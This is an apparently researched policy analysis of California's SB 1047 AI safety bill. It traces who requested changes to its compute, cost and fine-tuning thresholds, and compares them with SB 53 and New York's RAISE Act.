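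Sacks's accusation also fits SB 1047 poorly. Anthropic did not propose the bill, at first refused to support it, and was still unsure about it in August 2024. A month before the accusation, Amodei said the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, partly because detailed testing rules might soon be out of date. He preferred SB 53 because it distinguished between large and small companies, and said Anthropic did not want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025).

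Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill. Protecting small developers was therefore not enough to win its support, though the group may have had other objections.

The dispute returned in August 2026, after Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The investor Gavin Baker criticised the company on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks, who had by then left his government post, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slowed down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring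 to the offices that license American drivers, and that models would wait in long queues for approval.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, accepted that large companies can comply with regulation more easily, but doubted that this was a good reason to have no regulation. He wrote that restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is only partly helpful, because opening a restaurant costs far less than $100 million, while very few companies can train a frontier model even without regulation. Sacks's complaint about queues would not have applied to SB 1047, because developers would have assessed their own models and would not have needed the state's permission to release them.

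## Who shaped the bill's compute and cost thresholds

The thresholds decided which developers SB 1047 would cover, so anyone who wanted to shape the bill for private gain had good reason to start with them. Changes to them are fairly easy to trace because the legislature published each version of the text. Its records are less helpful for finding out who asked for the changes. The official history, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), lists the amendments of 20 March, 16 April and 30 April as the author's. But an author may amend a bill at someone else's request, and the history would not show it. Evidence of requests has to come from letters, committee analyses and public statements.

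### How the thresholds changed

"None known" in the table means there is no known request for that change. The last column lists the likely beneficiaries, whether or not they asked for anything.

| Date in 2024 | Change | Known requester | Stated reason | Likely beneficiary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 February | Covers models above 10^26 FLOP, or with similar performance | None known; the figure matches President Biden's 2023 order | Models larger than any yet trained need testing | Developers of existing models, which were all smaller |
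| April | Removes "in 2024" from the compute threshold | The author | Correcting a drafting leftover | Nobody in particular |
| 5 June | Adds a $100 million cost test and deletes the similar-performance test | None known for the cost test; critics had called the performance test unclear | Limiting the bill to the largest developers | Developers of cheaper models |
| 5 June | Makes a company responsible for a model it fine-tunes with more than 25 percent of the original compute | Open-source developers and a blogger who supported the bill | The needs of the open-source community | Companies that release open models |
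| June, in committee | Replaces the 25 percent rule with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | None known | None known for the figure | Companies that release the very largest open models |
| June, in committee | Lets a state body revise the compute thresholds from 2027 | The Assembly's privacy committee | New evidence about which models are dangerous | Depends on the revision |
| August | Adds a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | Anthropic, which asked for $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost | Protecting open-source developers | Companies that adapt open models |

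### Where 10^26 came from

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". It also covered any model likely to perform about as well as such a model on common capability benchmarks, including one that fell short on one benchmark but was about as capable overall. The bill set no cost threshold for any of these models.

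Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill used the same figure. The bill's definition of a large computing cluster, one capable of 10^20 operations a second, also matched the order's. Wiener and the sponsors could therefore adopt a public standard that large developers already had to track, without needing a company or donor to suggest one.

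Philanthropic money might have had some influence earlier, through Biden's order. Open Philanthropy had funded the RAND Corporation, which helped draft the order. But this does not show that RAND chose 10^26, or that Open Philanthropy cared which number the government used.

The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Wiener's technical reason for the threshold. A model's average performance rises fairly predictably with the compute used to train it, and the largest models so far were believed to have used only about 10^25 FLOP. Safety tests suggested that those models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs. Wiener thought it prudent to start testing for such capabilities once developers went well beyond that size. This reasoning supports a threshold somewhere above 10^25 FLOP, but not 10^26 in particular.

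The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Biden figure that SB 1047 adopted, though the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "comparable." With the European figure, SB 1047 might have covered the largest models already in use. With Biden's figure, it covered no developers at first, not even those that later fought the bill.

The similar-performance test would have made the bill stricter over time. As researchers found more efficient methods, developers would have needed fewer operations to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so the bill would have covered more models. The sponsors could plausibly have proposed the test, since they wanted the bill to keep up with the technology, but no known document shows who did.

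A coalition led by CalChamber attacked the whole definition in the spring, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice and that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The committee partly agreed. It asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as common, and Wiener promised to clarify the definition.

That hearing led to one small correction. Wiener agreed to remove the words "in 2024", which had been left in the main compute threshold by mistake. Read literally, they could have limited that threshold to models trained in 2024, so removing them made the bill broader.

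### Did CAIS want a threshold a thousand times lower?

In his Pirate Wires article, Ball wrote that CAIS had proposed "stringent regulations" earlier in 2024 on models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. He gave this as an example of a de facto ban on open-source models larger than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The claim remains unverified, so the figure is best attributed to Ball rather than CAIS.

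The effect of any such CAIS proposal would have depended on which models it covered. Biden's order also contained a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but only for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A proposal limited to those models would have affected few companies, while one that covered every kind of model would have reached startups and university laboratories, because a training run of 10^23 FLOP cost about $139,000 at 2024 prices.

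If Ball is right, CAIS co-sponsored a bill with a threshold a thousand times higher than it had wanted. That would weaken the charge that CAIS could write whatever it liked into the bill. It would also give opponents a reason to fear that CAIS saw SB 1047 as a first step and would ask for lower thresholds later. From June, however, no agency could lower the $100 million cost test, so the legislature would have had to pass another law to reach small developers.

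### The $100 million cost test

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced the similar-performance test with the cost test, which a model had to meet in addition to the compute threshold. The blogger thezvi called this "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, because the bill had changed from growing stricter over time to growing weaker.

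The cost of the computing can be worked out from the speed of a chip and its hourly price. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time. It then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour:

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $139 million, so the bill covers the model. Below $1.44 an hour, the same training run costs less than $100 million, and the bill no longer applies. The table shows how the real threshold would have risen as computing became cheaper.

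| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute above which a model is covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.25 | $17 million | 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

These prices are illustrative, and a faster chip at the same hourly price would have the same effect as a cheaper one. According to thezvi, Jack Clark of Anthropic had roughly estimated a few months earlier that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. If the lower estimate was right, the cost test raised the real threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP as soon as Wiener added it.

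The leading companies would have gained little, since they were likely to spend far more than $100 million on each new model. The change would mainly have exempted developers a year or two behind them. A company that spent $80 million on computing at $1 an hour could have trained a model with about 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, which the February version would have covered but the June version would not. Developers that found unusually efficient training methods also gained, because matching the performance of a larger model no longer brought them under the bill. thezvi hoped that the change would matter little in practice, because somebody else would already have trained and tested a bigger model.

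No one is known to have requested this cost test. CalChamber's coalition had complained that the definition was uncertain, and deleting the performance test removed part of the uncertainty. But in the passage that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the coalition argued that size was the wrong measure of risk altogether, and it did not ask for a minimum cost. The cost test was a second measure of size, so adding it did not answer the coalition's objection.

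The $100 million figure came from Wiener's office, which used it on the day he introduced the bill. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the office wrote that models above 10^26 FLOP "would cost over $100,000,000 to train" and that the bill created no new obligations for startups. The June amendment turned this description into a legal condition. That added a separate test, because models above 10^26 FLOP would cost that much only while computing stayed expensive.

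thezvi blamed industry lobbyists and exaggerated claims for bullying Wiener into the June changes. Trade associations had certainly been lobbying since the spring. But the public campaigns by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator began only after the amendment of 5 June, so the two firms could have influenced the cost test only through earlier private contact.

Trade associations paid for lobbying, and the cost test had some likely beneficiaries, but no evidence so far shows that the associations asked for the test. For now, that makes it a coincidence of interest. A more ordinary explanation is that Wiener wanted a simple answer to critics who said the bill would hurt startups. Fortune (2024) reported that he later defended the bill by pointing to its $100 million and $10 million limits, which would exempt most smaller startups.

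### Who answers for a modified model

The bill had to decide which company was responsible when one fine-tuned another's open model. The February text excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model from its definition of a derivative, so the original developer might have been responsible for a model that somebody else had retrained at great expense.

Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* described a third party who spends tens of millions of dollars making someone else's model more capable. This situation was unlikely but alarming for anyone who gave models away. A judge would probably dismiss a claim against the original developer, but the post recommended clarifying the law.

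The amendment of 5 June made anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the compute used in its original training take over responsibility for it. thezvi, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote that this was "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed". The suggestion is on record, and no payment behind it is known. Open-source developers also wanted protection. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quoted Wiener as saying that he had made significant earlier changes "to accommodate the unique needs of the open source community".

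The 25 percent rule lasted only a few weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a marked-up text for its 18 June hearing that replaced the rule with a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, the old rule gave 2.5 × 10^25, so the new figure may simply have been that number rounded up. A fixed number was also easier to use. Under the percentage rule, the original developer had to tell others how much compute it had used so they could work out whether they had crossed the threshold.

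The two rules differed greatly for larger models. If a model had been trained with 10^27 FLOP, another company would have become responsible for it under the 25 percent rule only after using 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to fine-tune it, which is more than the amount needed to train a covered model from scratch. Under the fixed rule, the company would have become responsible at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 percent of the original compute. The fixed rule would have benefited a company such as Meta if it released a model that large, because responsibility would have passed to others after less fine-tuning. Meta is not known to have requested this figure, and the benefit is not evidence that it did.

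The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that even the fixed figure was fair to the original developer, who would still be responsible for any fine-tuning below it. The committee cited leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, according to which GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. OpenAI said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original training text. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much retraining. It still left the number in place and relied on the state to correct it later.

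In July, Anthropic asked for a "more objective and predictable threshold" based on spending. It proposed that a fine-tuned model count as new once its fine-tuning had cost $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It said that fine-tuning on this scale was rare, and that under its proposal only larger, better-resourced companies would have to comply.

About three weeks later, Wiener accepted a limit of $10 million. The California Legislature's final text also kept the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the bill covered a company that fine-tuned a model only if it exceeded both. Of the threshold changes, this one has the clearest link to a company's request, because the dollar figure matches the request and the timing fits. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that legislators had accepted proposals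 from Anthropic and others to accommodate the open-source community. The CAIS Action Fund's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gave the same purpose for the $10 million limit but did not name Anthropic.

The $10 million minimum would have changed almost nothing at first. On the assumptions above, reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs $42 million at $2 an hour, about four times the minimum. The minimum would have mattered only if the price fell below 48 cents an hour or the state lowered the compute threshold. It served mainly as a guarantee to small companies, and the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* stressed that no government agency could change it.

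The part of Anthropic's proposal that legislators adopted had no obvious commercial value to the company. They did not adopt the 10 percent part, which might have helped it more. Under that part, the original developer of a model that cost $1 billion would have remained responsible until another company had spent $100 million on fine-tuning it. This would have burdened Meta, which gave its models away, more than Anthropic, which kept control of its own. Anthropic may not have had this in mind, and its stated reason is sensible.

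The August wording also seems to contain a mistake. Under the Legislature's final text, a fine-tuned copy counts as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this means a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters probably meant the opposite, since cheap fine-tuning is the easiest way to remove a model's safeguards. A court might have ignored the mistake, and developers would still have had to test for the risks of later modifications. If a court had followed the literal wording, companies that release open models would have benefited most, but no one is known to have requested that wording.

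### The power to revise the thresholds

The June amendments let the planned Frontier Model Division change both compute thresholds starting in 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave reasons for either lowering or raising them. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might prove dangerous as methods improved. Models trained with 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when others were a thousand times larger.

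The division's thresholds had to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. The division could not change the cost test. The committee acknowledged that if 10^26 FLOP of compute became cheap and models trained with that much proved dangerous, the legislature would have to act itself.

Because of this restriction, the state could not have widened the bill by lowering the compute threshold once the price fell below $1.44 a chip-hour in the example above. Below that price, $100 million would buy more than 10^26 FLOP, so any model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would have cost under $100 million and not been covered anyway. The state could still have narrowed the bill by raising the threshold.

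Anthropic asked legislators to let the Government Operations Agency raise the main threshold, but not lower it, after public comment. When legislators dropped the division in August, they gave the agency power to change the threshold without limiting it to increases. Falling prices might still have produced much the same result as an increase-only rule. The choice of agency is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than it seems, because the June amendments had already placed the division inside that agency.

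A threshold that could only rise would have helped every developer near it, not just Anthropic. Smaller rivals would have benefited more, since a leading developer's new models would probably have stayed above the threshold for years.

### Requests that failed

CalChamber's coalition made the most basic objection to the thresholds, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that small models could be more dangerous than large ones, so the definition was both too broad and too narrow. Newsom later gave a similar reason for his veto. The legislature, however, based every version of the bill on size. Although the coalition included some of the best-funded lobbyists in Sacramento, it got the vague benchmarks removed but not the thresholds.

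The Future of Life Institute also failed to get the changes it wanted. In the spring it asked Wiener to remove the $500 million harm threshold for cyberattacks and for crimes that a model committed autonomously. It called the figure "remarkably high" and argued that developers could hardly estimate such damage in early tests. It also wanted the rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to cover property damage, not just mass casualties.

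The $500 million damage threshold stayed in the final bill, and the weapons rule still required mass casualties. The June amendments made one change in the direction the institute wanted, allowing a cyberattack or autonomous crime to count as a critical harm if it caused mass casualties, whatever the financial damage. The institute had more success with independent audits, which it had asked for and legislators made mandatory in June.

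An institute funded by wealthy people worried about AI asked for a stricter harm threshold and was mostly refused. This is some evidence against the idea that such donors controlled the bill, but not strong evidence, because the institute was not a sponsor. A sponsor such as the CAIS Action Fund could make its requests in private, and a refusal would have left no public record.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

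SB 53 kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold in 2025, although President Trump had by then revoked the executive order that introduced it. The bill replaced SB 1047's training-cost threshold with one based on company size. New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same combination of compute and company size.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act after amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
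| Cost of training compute | More than $100 million | No test | No test |
| Annual company revenue | No test | More than $500 million for the full duties | More than $500 million for the full duties |

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million. The committee explained that this and other changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

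According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), companies that met the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still had to publish a high-level transparency report, while larger companies also had to publish a full safety framework. Supporters of SB 53 had argued that compute alone was already a narrow test, pointing out in a bill analysis from the California Legislature that companies able to train with 10^26 FLOP were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars".

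SB 53's switch from SB 1047's cost threshold to a revenue threshold helped some developers and hurt others. A company with $1 billion in revenue that trained a model with just over 10^26 FLOP for $50 million would have been exempt from SB 1047, but it has the full duties under SB 53. A startup with a costly model and little revenue has only the lighter duties. A large company also now stays covered even if computing gets cheaper.

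The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a compute cost of more than $100 million, much as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53, so she is the person known to have requested New York's revenue test.

Amodei said Anthropic had proposed the revenue exemption in California, which makes it another documented request from a company, although Anthropic was too large to benefit from it. The increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million looks more like a concession to industry than any change to SB 1047's thresholds does, because the committee openly linked the increase to the opposition. It helped only companies with revenue between those two figures that could also afford to train a model of that size, and there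 can't have been many of them.
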